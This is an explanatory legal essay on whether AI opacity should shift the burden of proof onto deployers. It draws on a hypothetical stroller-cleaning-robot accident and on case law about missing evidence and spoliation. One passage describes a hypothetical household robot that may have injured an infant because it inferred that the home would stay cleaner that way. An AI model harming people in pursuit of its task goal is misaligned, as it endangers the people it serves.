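# Should the Opacity of an AI System Shift the Burden of Proof onto Its Deployer?

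## The burden of proof and the kinds of AI opacity

The burden of proof determines which side in a lawsuit must establish the disputed facts, and therefore which side loses if neither can. In civil cases, it normally rests on the person who sues. The US Supreme Court treated this as the typical position in *Schaffer v. Weast* (2005), a case about schooling for disabled children.

The rule causes difficulty in claims over harm from artificial intelligence (AI) because many AI systems are opaque, meaning that people cannot fully tell how the system arrived at a given output. An injured person may know exactly what happened in the street or the clinic and still be unable to show what went wrong in the software. One proposal is to make the organisation that used the system prove that it was not at fault. Whether opacity justifies shifting the burden depends a good deal on the kind of opacity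 and on what exactly shifts.

### The stroller accident

*Liability Regimes in the Age of AI* (Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues, 2022), a paper by researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, illustrates the difficulty with a hypothetical accident. A fleet of autonomous robots cleans a city's pedestrian streets. Each robot carries cameras, radar and other sensors, and separate AI components find litter, detect obstacles and plan a path. One employee watches several robots from a remote control centre. A colourful baby stroller stands in front of an advertising banner with similar colours and patterns while the baby's guardian looks at a shop window. A robot drives into the stroller, damaging it and slightly injuring the baby.

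Why did the robot keep going? The researchers offer several explanations, and they point to different people.

| Possible cause | Whose conduct comes into question |
|---|---|
| The vision model took the stroller for part of the banner | The supplier of the vision system, or the robot's maker |
| An update had raised the score an object needs before the software treats it as an obstacle | The supplier of the vision system |
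| A fix for a known flaw never reached the robot | The supplier, if it sent the fix out late; the operator, if it did not install it |
| Vandals put printed stickers on the banner that confuse the vision model | The vandals, and perhaps a supplier that left a known weakness open |
| Someone blinded or jammed the sensors, or broke into the robot's control units | The attacker, and perhaps a maker that built in no safeguards |
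| The remote supervisor missed the danger | The operator, or the maker if the control screen was badly designed |

The raised detection threshold is the most instructive of these. Earlier versions of the software had reported obstacles that were not there and left stretches of pavement dirty, so the supplier raised the score an object needed to count as an obstacle. The stroller partly blended into the banner and scored too low, so the software discarded it. Even a complete account of that chain would leave room for argument, because somebody has to choose a threshold and every choice trades false detections against missed obstacles.

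Fernández Llorca and colleagues deliberately chose a hard case, so many real claims will be easier. They excluded situations in which insurance covers the damage or the victim has a contract with the operator, and they assumed a claimant who sues the suppliers of the AI components and must therefore go into the technical details.

### What the claimant must prove

In a negligence claim, the family must show that a defendant owed them a duty to take care, that it fell below the standard of a reasonable organisation in its position, and that this failing caused the injury. The usual test for causation is whether the harm would have happened without the failing. Against the operator, the family might have to prove that a safety update was available, that a careful operator would have installed it by then, and that the updated robot would have stopped. The last point is hard to establish without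 knowing how the vision model handled that scene.

A product liability claim is brought mainly against the manufacturer and does not require proof of carelessness. Under EU law, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The family must prove that the robot was defective and that the defect caused the injury. Both can be hard to prove, because a robot that misses one camouflaged stroller after thousands of safe trips is not obviously defective, and the vandals or hackers may still have been responsible.

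In a discrimination claim, the claimant must usually show either less favourable treatment because of a protected characteristic, such as sex or race, or a neutral-looking practice that puts a protected group at a disadvantage and that the defendant cannot justify. In *AI's "Black Box" Problem*, the legal scholar Simon Chesterman describes a résumé-screening system at Amazon that had learned from ten years of data to mark down applications from women. Amazon's own programmers discovered this, whereas a rejected applicant would have known only about her own rejection.

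Sometimes an injured person would lose even if the burden of proof moved to the defendant. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the body that reviews the law of England and Wales, describes a household robot that injures an infant while cleaning, although its makers tested it thoroughly and followed every applicable standard. Nobody knows whether the system mistook the infant for rubbish or inferred that the home would stay cleaner if the infant could not dirty it. The makers could argue that such harm was unforeseeable, though English law does not require the exact mechanism to be foreseeable. Their stronger defence is that they took all reasonable precautions. If that is true, they were not negligent, and even with the burden of proof on them they would win by proving those precautions. Strict liability goes further by making a defendant pay when a risk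 it created causes harm, however careful it was.

### Production, persuasion and presumptions

Lawyers use "burden of proof" for two duties, as the New York Courts' *What is burden of proof?* explains. The burden of production is the duty to present enough evidence for a court to decide rationally. The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince the court. The family might meet the burden of production with a video of the collision and an engineer's report, but could still lose at trial because the judge remained unsure.

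The standard of proof is how sure a judge must be that a fact is true. In ordinary civil cases in England and the United States, a fact counts as proved if it is more likely than not, meaning its probability is above one half. Some European courts require considerably more certainty. German judges, for example, must be personally convinced that the fact is true, with enough certainty to set doubt aside for practical purposes, though not to rule it out entirely. If such probabilities could be measured, a family whose claim was 60% likely to be true would win in London and probably lose in Berlin.

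Courts treat a disputed fact as either true or false, however close the evidence comes to proving it. In *In re B (Children)* (2008), a child protection case in the House of Lords, Lord Hoffmann described the law as a binary system whose only values are 0 and 1. If the court is in doubt, it applies the burden of proof and treats the fact as not having happened, because the party who had to prove it has failed to do so.

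Under a rebuttable presumption, once a party proves one fact, the court treats a second fact as true unless the opponent rebuts it. In the standard example, proof that somebody posted a letter counts as proof that it arrived. Presumptions can be weak or strong. The weak form, which a legal text on the database vLex calls the "bursting bubble" theory, shifts only the burden of production. US federal courts follow it by default. The Federal Rules of Evidence's *Rule 301. Presumptions in Civil Cases Generally* requires the opponent to produce evidence against the presumed fact but leaves the burden of persuasion where it was. The strong form shifts the burden of persuasion as well.

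The difference could decide the stroller case. Suppose a court presumes a defect whenever a cleaning robot hits a stationary object. Under the weak form, if the maker called an engineer to testify that the vision system had passed all its tests, the family would again have to convince the court that the robot was defective. Under the strong form, that testimony would help the maker only if it persuaded the court that there was no defect. English lawyers draw a similar distinction between an evidential burden and a legal burden. Lord Sumption (2018) stressed that the two are quite different in *Volcafe Ltd and others v Compania Sud Americana De Vapores SA*, a UK Supreme Court judgment. Proposals to "shift the burden" onto the users of AI do not always make clear which burden would shift.

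### When the burden decides the case

Sumption remarked that courts very rarely decide questions of fact on the burden of proof, because the trial judge can usually find some evidence, however slight, to break the impasse. Driscoll (2005), then the Massachusetts commissioner of education, told schools after the Supreme Court's ruling in *Schaffer* that the burden matters when the two sides' evidence is perfectly balanced, and that such cases are rare.

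The burden of proof also decides cases in which the evidence is too thin for any explanation to convince, not just those in which it is evenly balanced. The Popi M sank in calm seas and fair weather after water poured in through a hole in its side. The owners could collect on their insurance if a peril of the sea had caused the loss, and they suggested a collision with a submarine. The insurers blamed wear and tear. The trial judge rejected the insurers' theory and accepted the submarine theory, which he thought extremely improbable, because it was the only one left. The House of Lords reversed the decision. In *Rhesa Shipping Co SA v Edmonds (The Popi M)* (1985), Lord Brandon held that a judge does not have to choose between two bad explanations. Elimination works only when all the relevant facts are known, and here they were not, because the wreck lay in deep water. The judge could have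 found that the cause remained in doubt. The owners would then have lost, because they bore the burden of proof and the insurers did not have to prove any cause.

The stroller accident could easily end the same way. Suppose a court puts the probability that the raised threshold caused the accident at 35%, the operator's failure to install an update at 25%, the stickers at 20%, and a sensor attack or something unknown at 20%. No cause reaches 50%, so the family's claim against each defendant fails, even though there is a 60% chance that either the supplier or the operator was responsible. If one company had both supplied the vision system and run the robots, the family would be in a stronger position, since it could argue that the company was responsible either way. Judges seldom reason in percentages and may distrust such calculations, but the example shows why a long supply chain hurts claimants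 even without opacity.

Whether AI makes undecided cases common depends on how often the slight evidence that Sumption had in mind will exist. That is an empirical question, and few such cases have reached the courts.

### Three sources of opacity

Burrell's *How the machine thinks* (2016) separates deliberate secrecy by companies or states, technical illiteracy, and opacity that arises from how machine learning works at scale. Chesterman's division into proprietary, complex and natural opacity is similar. Both lists include systems that a specialist could explain to a court. In a lawsuit, that kind of opacity is mostly a problem of money. It can be serious for a family whose baby was slightly injured, but courts already deal with it by hearing experts. Neither list has a separate category for missing records, which matter a great deal in litigation. A different division is therefore more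 useful for questions of proof.

**Secrecy** is opacity that arises when somebody withholds information that exists. The vision supplier's files may well show when it raised the detection threshold and what its engineers expected to happen. In *State v Loomis*, a Wisconsin sentencing case that the Law Commission discusses, the court never saw the method behind a tool for scoring the risk of reoffending, which was a trade secret. The holder can end this kind of opacity by disclosing the information, and a court can order disclosure.

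**Missing records.** The information could have existed, but nobody kept it. A log is a stored record of a system's inputs, outputs, version and settings at a given time. If the robot overwrote its camera images an hour after the collision, no court order can recover them. Only the maker and the operator could have prevented this, because the maker decided what the robot would record and the operator may have decided how long to store it.

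**Intrinsic opacity** occurs when all the information is available but nobody can interpret it. Engineers train a modern vision model instead of writing its rules by hand. Training adjusts a very large number of internal values, called parameters, until the model's outputs fit the training examples. An expert can inspect every parameter and find none that stands for "ignore strollers in front of banners". With complete access and good logs, the expert might establish that the robot did not register the stroller and still be unable to explain why. At present no party can fully remove this kind of opacity after an accident, although research on interpretability (how well people can understand how a model produces its outputs) aims to reduce it.

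Secrecy and missing records are both chosen opacity, because the defendant could have avoided them. The boundary between chosen and intrinsic opacity is not perfectly sharp. Fernández Llorca and colleagues also consider a delivery drone that uses a single model to turn raw sensor data into rotor commands. This drone never produces a readable list of detected obstacles, though one with separate components might. Its opacity is intrinsic in that nobody can interpret the model afterwards, but it is also chosen, because somebody decided to build the drone that way.

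### Deployers, developers and four possible responses

The choices above belong to different organisations. A deployer is the organisation that uses an AI system in its work, in this case the city or the contractor that cleans its streets. A developer builds or markets the system, as the robot's maker and the vision supplier do. The EU's AI Act calls the developer the "provider", and product liability law uses the term "manufacturer". One company can be both deployer and developer, but when they are separate, control is divided between them. The Law Commission gives the example of a hospital that uses a diagnostic system. The hospital can stop using the system at any moment but may have had little say in its design, while a firm that prepared the training data may have shaped the system's behaviour without any contact with patients.

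Should the law respond to a system's opacity by making the deployer prove that it was not at fault? Fernández Llorca and colleagues conclude that victims need some relief from the burden of proof but leave its form open. There are four broad possibilities.

The law can leave the burden where it is. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group that issues legal statements on new technology, took roughly this view in 2026. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), the taskforce accepts that opacity can make causation hard to prove but considers the difficulty neither worse than nor different in kind from those courts handle in other fields. The Law Gazette reported that a speaker at the launch called the gap more theoretical than real but conceded that certainty might have to wait for decided cases. The statement does not bind any court.

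A second option is to lower the standard of proof, so that the family wins by showing, say, a substantial possibility that the raised threshold caused the collision. On the invented figures above, the supplier would then have to pay damages for a 35% chance that the threshold was the cause, even though the collision more likely than not had another cause.

Lawmakers can also presume a single element of the claim and leave the claimant to prove the rest. For instance, if the family proves that the operator neglected its updates, the court might presume that the neglect caused the collision. The EU does this for defective products, with presumptions of defect and of causation.

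The most far-reaching of the four is to reverse the whole burden. The family would prove the collision and the injury, and the city would have to prove that it took reasonable care or that its failings did not cause the injury. The city would lose whenever the evidence left the court undecided, even if the doubt came from a vision model that its staff could not examine.

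## Existing rules for evidence a defendant controls or destroys

Long before AI systems existed, courts eased the claimant's burden of proof in some cases, usually because the defendant held the evidence or had destroyed it. Some of these rules apply only if the defendant behaved badly, while others apply to anyone who controlled the thing that caused the harm. Most of them do not fully reverse the burden.

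### The missing jewel

In *Armory v Delamirie* (1722), a chimney sweep's boy sued a goldsmith over a jewel he had found and taken to the goldsmith's shop. An apprentice had removed the stone from its setting, and when the boy refused the few pence he was offered for it, the shop gave him back only the empty socket. The Court of King's Bench had to value a stone it could not inspect, so people in the trade testified to what a jewel of the best quality that fit the socket would be worth. The Chief Justice told the jury to presume the strongest against the goldsmith and award that value unless he produced the stone and showed that it was a lesser one, and the jury did so.

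Therefore, only the burden of persuasion on the stone's quality moved to the goldsmith. The boy still had to prove that the shop had taken the stone, and the size of the socket limited the presumption.

Lawyers associate *Armory v Delamirie* with a Latin maxim under which courts presume everything against a person who destroys evidence. In *Liability Under Uncertainty*, Porat and Stein (1999) observed that courts had still not settled which inferences the maxim allows. If the stone had been poor, the goldsmith would have had every reason to produce it, so the presumption makes sense as a guess about the facts. But the Chief Justice may equally have wanted to punish the goldsmith and deter others from doing the same.

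### Lost data in the US federal courts

American lawyers call the wrongful loss of evidence spoliation. In *Fast v. GoDaddy.com LLC et al* (2022), the U.S. District Court for the District of Arizona defined it as destroying or materially altering evidence, or failing to preserve it for another's use in litigation. A party commits spoliation only if it already had a duty to preserve the evidence, which normally arises when the party can foresee a lawsuit.

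Until 2015, the federal appeal courts disagreed about whether negligence was enough to justify an adverse inference, a conclusion that missing evidence would have hurt the party who failed to produce it. The article *Rule 37(e)* (2015), in the journal *Judicature*, lists the First, Second, Sixth and Ninth Circuits among those that had accepted negligence as sufficient in at least some circumstances. The current version of Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which took effect on December 1, 2015, no longer allows negligence to justify an adverse inference when the missing evidence is electronic data.

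Under the rule, a court must first find that a party should have preserved the data because of actual or expected litigation, that the party lost it by failing to take reasonable steps, and that nobody can restore or replace it. If the loss prejudices another party, the court may then order measures no greater than necessary to cure the prejudice. The court may impose the most severe sanctions only if the party acted with the intent to deprive another party of the data, which Allman (2024) calls "specific intent". These sanctions are presuming that the data was unfavourable, telling a jury that it may or must presume so, and ending the case by dismissal or default judgment.

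*Borum et al v. Brentwood Village, LLC et al* (2019), in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, illustrates the difference. An employee of One DC, one of the plaintiffs, had deleted relevant data after the suit began, and the defendants asked the court to dismiss One DC from the case. The court refused because it did not find that One DC had meant to deprive them of the data, but it awarded them some of their fees and costs. The case also shows that the rule binds claimants as well as defendants.

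The committee that drafted the rule explained in its official note that it required intent because careless people lose helpful and harmful data alike, so a careless loss is no sign that the data was harmful. It also wanted to stop companies from spending heavily to keep everything for fear of a sanction.

Suppose the contractor in the stroller accident scrapped the robot and overwrote its camera images, both through carelessness. The robot is a physical object, so a court in a circuit that accepts negligence could still draw an adverse inference from its loss. The images are electronic data, so the same court would have to find intent before drawing that inference from their loss. This is a little odd, because the images are probably the better evidence. Rule 37(e) also creates no duty to record data in the first place, so it does not apply when a maker never built a log into its robot.

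### Records that a defendant had a duty to keep

English courts can count the absence of a record against a defendant who never made one. Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, discusses a 2010 case about noise at work, *Keefe v The Isle of Man Steam Packet Co*. The employer had failed to carry out noise assessments that the law required, so the claimant had no measurements to rely on. The Court of Appeal judged the claimant's evidence more generously and the employer's more sceptically.

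Whether a defendant had a duty to keep a record greatly affects whether a court will hold its absence against them. In *Shawe-Lincoln v Neelakandan* (2012), a medical negligence case, the defendant did not produce a call log, and the claimant asked the judge to infer that it would have helped the claim. The judge declined because nobody had shown a duty to preserve it. He also considered how closely the missing material related to the alleged failing. As Berz points out, such inferences do not formally reverse the burden of proof. The judge still decides whether the claimant has proved the case, but does so with less evidence than usual and some suspicion of the party responsible for the gap.

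Berz argues that courts could apply the same reasoning to a hospital that fails to retain an AI system's outputs or to document how its doctors used them. The EU AI Act would strengthen this argument. Once its rules for high-risk systems apply, deployers will have to keep the automatically generated logs they control for at least six months, so a deployer without logs will find it harder to claim that it wasn't expected to keep any.

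German courts have a wider range of responses under the doctrine of *Beweisvereitelung*, or obstruction of proof. Under the Code of Civil Procedure, if a party destroys a document to stop an opponent from using it, the court may accept the opponent's account of its contents. Judges have extended this rule to other kinds of evidence and to negligent obstruction. They look for fault both in the loss of the object and in the failure to realise that somebody would need it as proof. Their responses range from viewing the opponent's evidence more generously to fully reversing the burden of persuasion.

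The German Civil Code has a more specific rule for medical treatment. If a doctor does not record a medically necessary measure, or does not keep the patient's file, the court presumes that the doctor did not take the measure. The presumption covers only that fact, so the patient still has to prove that the omission caused the injury, unless another rule helps.

### When the accident itself suggests negligence

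In *Byrne v Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window onto a man in the street. He could not say what had happened inside the warehouse, and the owner argued that without such evidence there was no case to answer. Chief Baron Pollock held that the accident was itself evidence of negligence, because barrels do not normally fall out of windows unless somebody has been careless.

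The principle became known as *res ipsa loquitur*, "the thing speaks for itself". Two years later, in a case about falling sugar bags, Chief Justice Erle gave its usual formulation. The defendant or its servants must have been managing the thing that caused the accident, and the accident must be of a kind that does not ordinarily happen if those in charge take proper care. If both conditions are met and the defendant offers no explanation, a court may infer negligence. The claimant does not have to show that anybody lost or hid evidence.

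In England and most of the United States, the court may draw the inference but doesn't have to, and the burden of persuasion stays with the claimant. In practice, the defendant has to produce an explanation or risk losing. Israeli courts have gone further and found for the claimant unless the defendant disproves negligence.

The doctrine's broadest application is in *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), a Supreme Court of California case. A patient woke from an appendix operation with pain in his right arm and shoulder that worsened until he could not lift or rotate the arm. His medical experts attributed the injury to physical force, probably pressure. He sued the doctors and nurses who had attended him, several of whom worked for different employers, but he could not identify the person or the instrument that had hurt him. The court held that everyone who had controlled his body or the instruments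 bore a "burden of initial explanation". It reasoned that otherwise a patient under anaesthetic could win only if the staff chose to reveal who was to blame.

At the retrial in *Ybarra v. Spangard*, the people who had attended Ybarra testified that they had seen nothing that could have caused his injury. The judge still found against every defendant, and the California Court of Appeal upheld the result in 1949. A burden of "initial explanation" sounds like a burden of production, but here a denial from each witness did not discharge it.

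#### Missed diagnoses by medical AI

Some scholars see a similarity between the unconscious patient and a patient whom an opaque system has misdiagnosed. Duffourc and Gerke (2024), in *Decoding U.S. Tort Liability in Healthcare's Black-Box AI Era*, set out what an American court would look for before inferring negligence:

- the healthcare provider had exclusive control of the AI system
- the injury is of a kind that typically does not occur without negligence
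- the patient was not negligent
- the provider is in a better position to explain what happened.

They also describe a hypothetical system that reads head scans on its own. It refers patients with positive scans to a specialist, but nobody reviews the negative ones. The system wrongly clears a patient, who goes untreated and is harmed. The patient was plainly not to blame, but the other conditions are harder to meet.

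Even a carefully tested system makes some mistakes, so a missed finding is weaker evidence of negligence than a falling barrel. Suppose that one hospital in ten runs the system carelessly, and that the system misses 6% of brain bleeds in those hospitals and 2% in the careful ones. If every hospital sees the same number of brain bleeds, a quarter of the misses happen in careless hospitals. On these invented figures, a miss raises the probability of negligence from 10% to 25%, which is still well below one half. The claimant would need further evidence, such as a run of similar errors or an error so gross that a careful hospital would have caught it.

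Berz reaches a similar conclusion and adds that control is often spread across developers, hospitals and clinicians. A hospital does have some control, since it chose the system and can switch it off. But that does not enable it to explain what the system did, and the doctrine depends partly on the defendant being able to explain. *Ybarra* also involved an injury to a healthy part of the body, well away from the operation. The court expressly distinguished that from poor treatment of the original complaint, which is what a missed diagnosis usually is.

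### Two hunters and one pellet

Charles Summers went quail hunting with two other men in November 1945. A bird flew up between them, and both companions fired towards Summers from about 75 yards away. One pellet hit him in the eye and another in the lip. Both men had been negligent, but the trial court could not tell which man's gun had fired the pellet that hit his eye.

In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), Summers proved that two men had fired negligently, but not which of them had fired the pellet that injured him. Under the ordinary rule he would have lost against both, since neither was more likely than not to have fired it. The Supreme Court of California instead shifted the burden of persuasion, but only on causation, requiring each man to prove that he had not caused the injury. Neither could, so each was liable for all the damage, and the court left them to divide the cost between themselves.

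The more convincing of the court's two reasons is that both men were wrongdoers whose combined negligence had created the doubt. If one could escape liability because of it, so could the other, and Summers would have no remedy. The court also said, citing *Ybarra*, that defendants are ordinarily in a far better position to show which of them caused the harm. But these two had fired the same size of shot at about the same moment, and may have had no better idea than Summers whose pellet hit him.

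*Summers* would help the stroller family only if they proved that both the operator and the vision supplier had been negligent and that one of them had caused the collision. Vandals or hackers may have caused it instead, so the case falls outside the rule.

### The fowl pest decision

In 1963 a German poultry farmer had a vet vaccinate the farm's chickens against fowl pest. The disease broke out a few days later and killed more than 4,000 birds. The vaccine came from a batch contaminated with live virus. The farmer could prove all this but could not show that anyone at the manufacturer had been careless, and German law at the time required fault.

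The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, ruled in 1968 that the manufacturer had to prove it was not at fault. A manufacturer organises and supervises its own production, so it can explain what went wrong much more easily than a customer, who cannot see into the factory. The court did not require any sign that the manufacturer had destroyed records or behaved suspiciously.

This is the existing rule closest to the proposal for AI, because it moves the burden of persuasion on fault to a defendant whose only connection with the missing evidence is that the events happened on its premises. The claimant keeps the other burdens of proof. The farmer had to prove that the vaccine was defective when it left the factory and that the defect killed the birds. Someone injured by an AI system may have trouble proving the same two points.

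The court later eased the burden of proving a defect too, in a narrower set of cases. In 1988 it considered the case of a child injured by an exploding lemonade bottle. Nobody could tell whether the glass was damaged before or after the bottle left the drinks company. The court held that a company refilling used bottles had a duty to check them and keep a record of the results. If the company had neglected that duty, it would have to prove that the bottle was sound when it left.

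### Losing evidence as a harm in itself

Porat and Stein think these rules are scattered attempts to deal with one problem, which they call evidential damage. Someone who negligently makes a case harder to prove has harmed the person who needed the proof, even if someone else caused the original injury. They argue that the law should treat this as a harm in its own right and provide a remedy.

Evidence, they write, belongs to the world of inferences, so it includes more than documents and objects. A person can burn a paper without affecting the case if there is a copy, and can also make an inference unavailable without touching any physical thing. They therefore consider spoliation doctrine too narrow, because it concentrates on physical destruction and courts usually require intent before they treat spoliation as a tort (a wrong for which the victim can sue).

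They propose two remedies. One is damages for the amount by which losing the evidence reduced the claim's settlement value. Suppose a claim is worth £100,000 and the claimant's chance of winning would be 70% with the robot's logs but is 30% without them. Ignoring legal costs, the evidential damage is roughly £40,000. A claimant could seek these damages from someone outside the lawsuit, such as a hosting company that carelessly deleted the logs.

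The other remedy applies when the responsible person is a party to the case. If the court is still undecided after hearing all the evidence, it should rule against the party who caused the doubt. A defendant who lost some records could still win on the evidence that remains. An Alaska court had already taken a similar approach in 1994, when it held that negligently failing to keep medical records justified shifting the burden of persuasion on malpractice.

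Porat and Stein justify the scheme in two ways. A person deprived of information she was entitled to is less able to pursue her legal rights, so compensation restores something that was hers. Liability also encourages people to preserve evidence, though only until the precautions cost more than the damage they prevent. In *Evidential Damage*, Stein (2014) later used a Florida malpractice ruling, *Saunders v. Dickens*, to argue that courts need a systematic remedy.

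Porat and Stein say that claims for evidential damage would not flood the courts, because such a claim always accompanies a claim for some other injury. The California Supreme Court, however, was concerned about the burden of separate claims over lost evidence, which the state's lower courts had allowed. In *Cedars-Sinai Medical Center v. Superior Court* (1998), a child injured at birth alleged that a hospital had destroyed records, including strips from a fetal heart monitor. The Supreme Court refused to let one party sue another for deliberately destroying evidence when the victim learned of it before trial. It thought that existing sanctions were usually adequate and that separate claims would add cost and speculation, since nobody could know what the lost records would have shown.

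That objection is strong against the damages remedy, because figures like the 70% and 30% above would be very hard to prove. It is weaker against shifting the burden of persuasion, because an undecided judge does not need to put a value on the missing log. Porat and Stein allow either remedy only if the claimant was entitled to the evidence and the defendant negligently deprived her of it.

### Inference, deterrence and fairness

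Courts often give several reasons for these rules at once. It is worth separating them, because each supports a different rule.

People rarely destroy evidence that would help them, so deliberate destruction suggests that the evidence was damaging. Suppose a company's logs are equally likely to be damaging or harmless, and the company would deliberately delete damaging logs 40% of the time and harmless ones 5% of the time. Once a court learns that the company deliberately deleted them, the probability that they were damaging rises from 50% to about 89%. If the company lost them through carelessness, and careless loss is equally likely for both kinds, the probability stays at 50%. Rule 37(e) follows this logic, which gives a court no reason to presume anything against a party whose conduct isn't evidence of what the lost material contained.

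The deterrence rationale applies whatever the lost evidence contained. If losing a log improves a company's chances in court, the company has an incentive to lose it, or at least to take little care in keeping it. A presumption removes that advantage, so it can be justified even against negligent defendants, when no one knows what their lost logs contained. However, careful companies may respond by storing far more than anyone will use, and deterrence only works on things a defendant can change.

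Fairness to the party without access depends on which side could find out what happened, and it applies even if the defendant did nothing suspicious. The unconscious patient and the poultry farmer could not have investigated the operating theatre or the vaccine factory, but the people in charge could. This reason is weaker when the defendant cannot find out either, as was probably true of the two hunters. The justification then has to rest mostly on the defendants' wrongdoing.

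Courts have seldom shifted the burden of proof solely because the defendant had better access to the evidence. Almost every defendant knows more than the claimant about its own conduct, so a rule based on access alone would reverse the burden in most lawsuits. The fowl pest decision required proof of a defect and of an injury caused by it, and *res ipsa loquitur* requires control by the defendant and an unusual accident. Whether any of these reasons applies to a model that nobody can interpret depends on what the defendant could have known, what evidence it could have kept, and whether it could have built the system differently.

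| Rule | Blame, control or access | What shifts |
|---|---|---|
| The missing jewel | Blame: the goldsmith wrongfully kept the stone | Persuasion, on the stone's value |
| Rule 37(e), severest sanctions | Blame: intent to deprive another party of the data | Neither burden as such; the court may presume that the data was unfavourable or end the case |
| English inferences from missing records | Usually blame: breach of a duty to make or keep the record | Neither burden formally; the judge views the claimant's evidence more generously |
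| German obstruction of proof | Blame: deliberate or negligent obstruction | Anything from easier proof to persuasion |
| *Res ipsa loquitur* in England and most US states | Control, plus an accident that suggests negligence | Production in practice; persuasion stays with the claimant |
| The unconscious patient in California | Control of the patient or the instruments, plus an unusual injury | Production in name, though bare denials did not suffice |
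| The two hunters | Blame: each defendant was negligent | Persuasion, on causation |
| The fowl pest decision | Control and better access, once the claimant proves a defect and causation | Persuasion, on fault |
| Porat and Stein's proposal | Blame: negligently depriving someone of evidence | Persuasion if the court is undecided, or damages instead |

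## Whether an uninterpretable model is like missing evidence

The simplest argument for shifting the burden of proof is an analogy with missing evidence. A court may presume the worst of a goldsmith who withholds a jewel, so perhaps it should also presume the worst of a company whose AI system nobody can interpret, since the court again lacks evidence that might settle the case. The analogy assumes that failing to explain a system is like withholding or losing evidence, and whether that is true depends on why the system is opaque.

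### The insurer's prediction tool

nH Predict is an AI tool that predicts how long elderly patients will take to recover after a stay in hospital. UnitedHealth, a US health insurer, used it to recommend how long to pay for nursing and rehabilitation under its Medicare Advantage plans, which are privately run plans within the public health insurance scheme for older people. As Cofone recounts in *The Black Box is Usually a Choice* (2026), the company called it a "care-support tool", but the news outlet STAT found that managers had set staff a target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of its predictions. A US Senate investigation later found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for this kind of care had more than doubled after the tool went live.

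The estate of Gene B. Lokken and other claimants sued in November 2023. According to the lawsuit, patients won about nine in ten of their appeals against nH Predict denials, but fewer than one patient in 500 appealed. Out of every 10,000 patients refused coverage, then, fewer than 20 appealed and at most about 18 won. Cofone takes these figures as a sign of widespread errors, almost none of which were corrected. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) aims to put in context a social media post that cited a "90% error rate". The appeal figures are a reason to look further, but they do not establish that rate, because the few patients who appealed may have had unusually strong cases.

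UnitedHealth fought for years to limit what it had to disclose. In March 2026 the court ordered it to produce policies, training materials, employee performance records and documents on how its internal AI review board worked. Such documents can show how closely staff followed the model's predictions and whether anyone checked them, so answering those questions doesn't require reading the model's parameters.

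The analogy with the missing jewel works well because the company had the evidence and the claimants did not. But the goldsmith could have defeated the presumption by producing the stone, and a company that obeys a disclosure order has done much the same. Secrecy therefore justifies a presumption mainly against a defendant that refuses to disclose. The best reason for extending the presumption to defendants that do disclose is delay, since the order came 28 months after the lawsuit began, which is a long time for elderly patients who need care now.

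### When secrecy is justified

In *Algorithmic Transparency as a Principal-Agent Problem*, Cofone and Strandburg (2026) try to separate justified secrecy from impermissible secrecy. A principal-agent problem arises when an agent acts on behalf of someone else, the principal, but knows more than the principal and has different interests. Cofone and Strandburg regard public bodies as agents of the public. They regard private firms that decide who gets a job, a loan or a home the same way, because the law restricts how those firms may decide. A firm can save money by tolerating errors that harm other people, and secrecy stops the public from noticing. Cofone and Strandburg therefore want courts and regulators to treat a firm's reasons for secrecy as "rebuttable rather than dispositive".

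They propose disclosure in stages. Organisations that make important decisions with AI would first have to publish their results for different social groups, along with an error profile showing how often the system wrongly favours people and how often it wrongly rejects them. Large differences between groups, or far more errors of one kind than the other, would create a rebuttable presumption in favour of further disclosure. The organisation could still justify the pattern, much as criminal courts accept some wrongful acquittals to avoid wrongful convictions. Without a good justification, the organisation would have to reveal more about its data and design, if necessary only to an auditor or a regulator.

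The breakdown by group matters because an average can hide large differences between groups. In Cofone and Strandburg's example, a system with a 10% error rate overall is right about 97% of one group and only 65% of another, which is possible if the second group makes up about 22% of the people concerned. If an organisation had never calculated its error rates, Cofone and Strandburg would count that as a failure in itself, not an excuse, and they suggest that policymakers might ban further use of the system.

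This presumption leads to disclosure, not damages. An insurer whose errors fell mostly on one group would have to explain why, but a particular patient would still have to prove her own case. The presumption is therefore a much smaller change than making the insurer prove it was not at fault.

#### Gaming and trade secrets

Organisations often object that people would game a system they understood. Cofone and Strandburg reply that gaming is possible only under quite narrow conditions. The system must rely on a loose stand-in for what it is supposed to measure, people must be able to change that stand-in easily, and the change must not make them any more deserving. A charity that favours applicants with ten hours of volunteering can be gamed, but hardly anybody would volunteer ten hours a week for five years just to get the job. Disclosure can sometimes ruin even an accurate indicator. Police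 who identify gang members by watching a secret hideout, for example, will lose that indicator once the gang finds out. But an nH Predict patient who learned that most appeals succeed could do little with the information except appeal.

The trade-secret objection is stronger. Developing an AI system can be expensive, and a competitor who can copy one avoids the expense. Cofone and Strandburg accept that this argument is serious when the system is highly accurate and the market is competitive. They find it weak when a public body has already paid for the development through its contract, and even weaker when the system is inaccurate, because it then contains little worth copying.

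They also argue that trade secrecy protects decision systems for too long. Competitors can normally buy a product and work out how it was made, which limits how long a secret lasts. But a decision system's results are scattered among thousands of individuals, and often only the organisation using it can see them together. Secrecy about errors also prevents the public from judging a system's quality, so developers may profit without improving it.

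A judge can protect trade secrets in a lawsuit by examining the documents in private, or by issuing a protective order that lets only the other side's lawyers and experts see them. Trade secrecy is a good reason to limit who sees the evidence, but not a reason for the claimant to lose for lack of it.

### The log that nobody kept

*Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies* (2019) comes closest to a worked-out rule on missing records for AI. The European Commission set up the group that wrote it, the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, but the members were independent and spoke only for themselves. The report recommends that producers build in a means of recording information where appropriate and proportionate. *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, a set of slides by Devillier, one of the members, lists the factors that should count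 as the type and size of the risk, whether the information is available in some other way, technical feasibility and cost.

The group attached a presumption to this duty. According to the legal news service Out-Law, if the log was absent or the victim did not get reasonable access to it, the court would presume whatever element of the claim the missing information was needed to prove, unless the defendant disproved it.

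Suppose the cleaning robot that hit the stroller should have recorded its software version but did not. The court would presume that the operator had failed to install the available update. The operator could rebut this with evidence such as a technician's dated work report. The family would still have to prove that the updated robot would have stopped, unless a proper log would also have settled that question.

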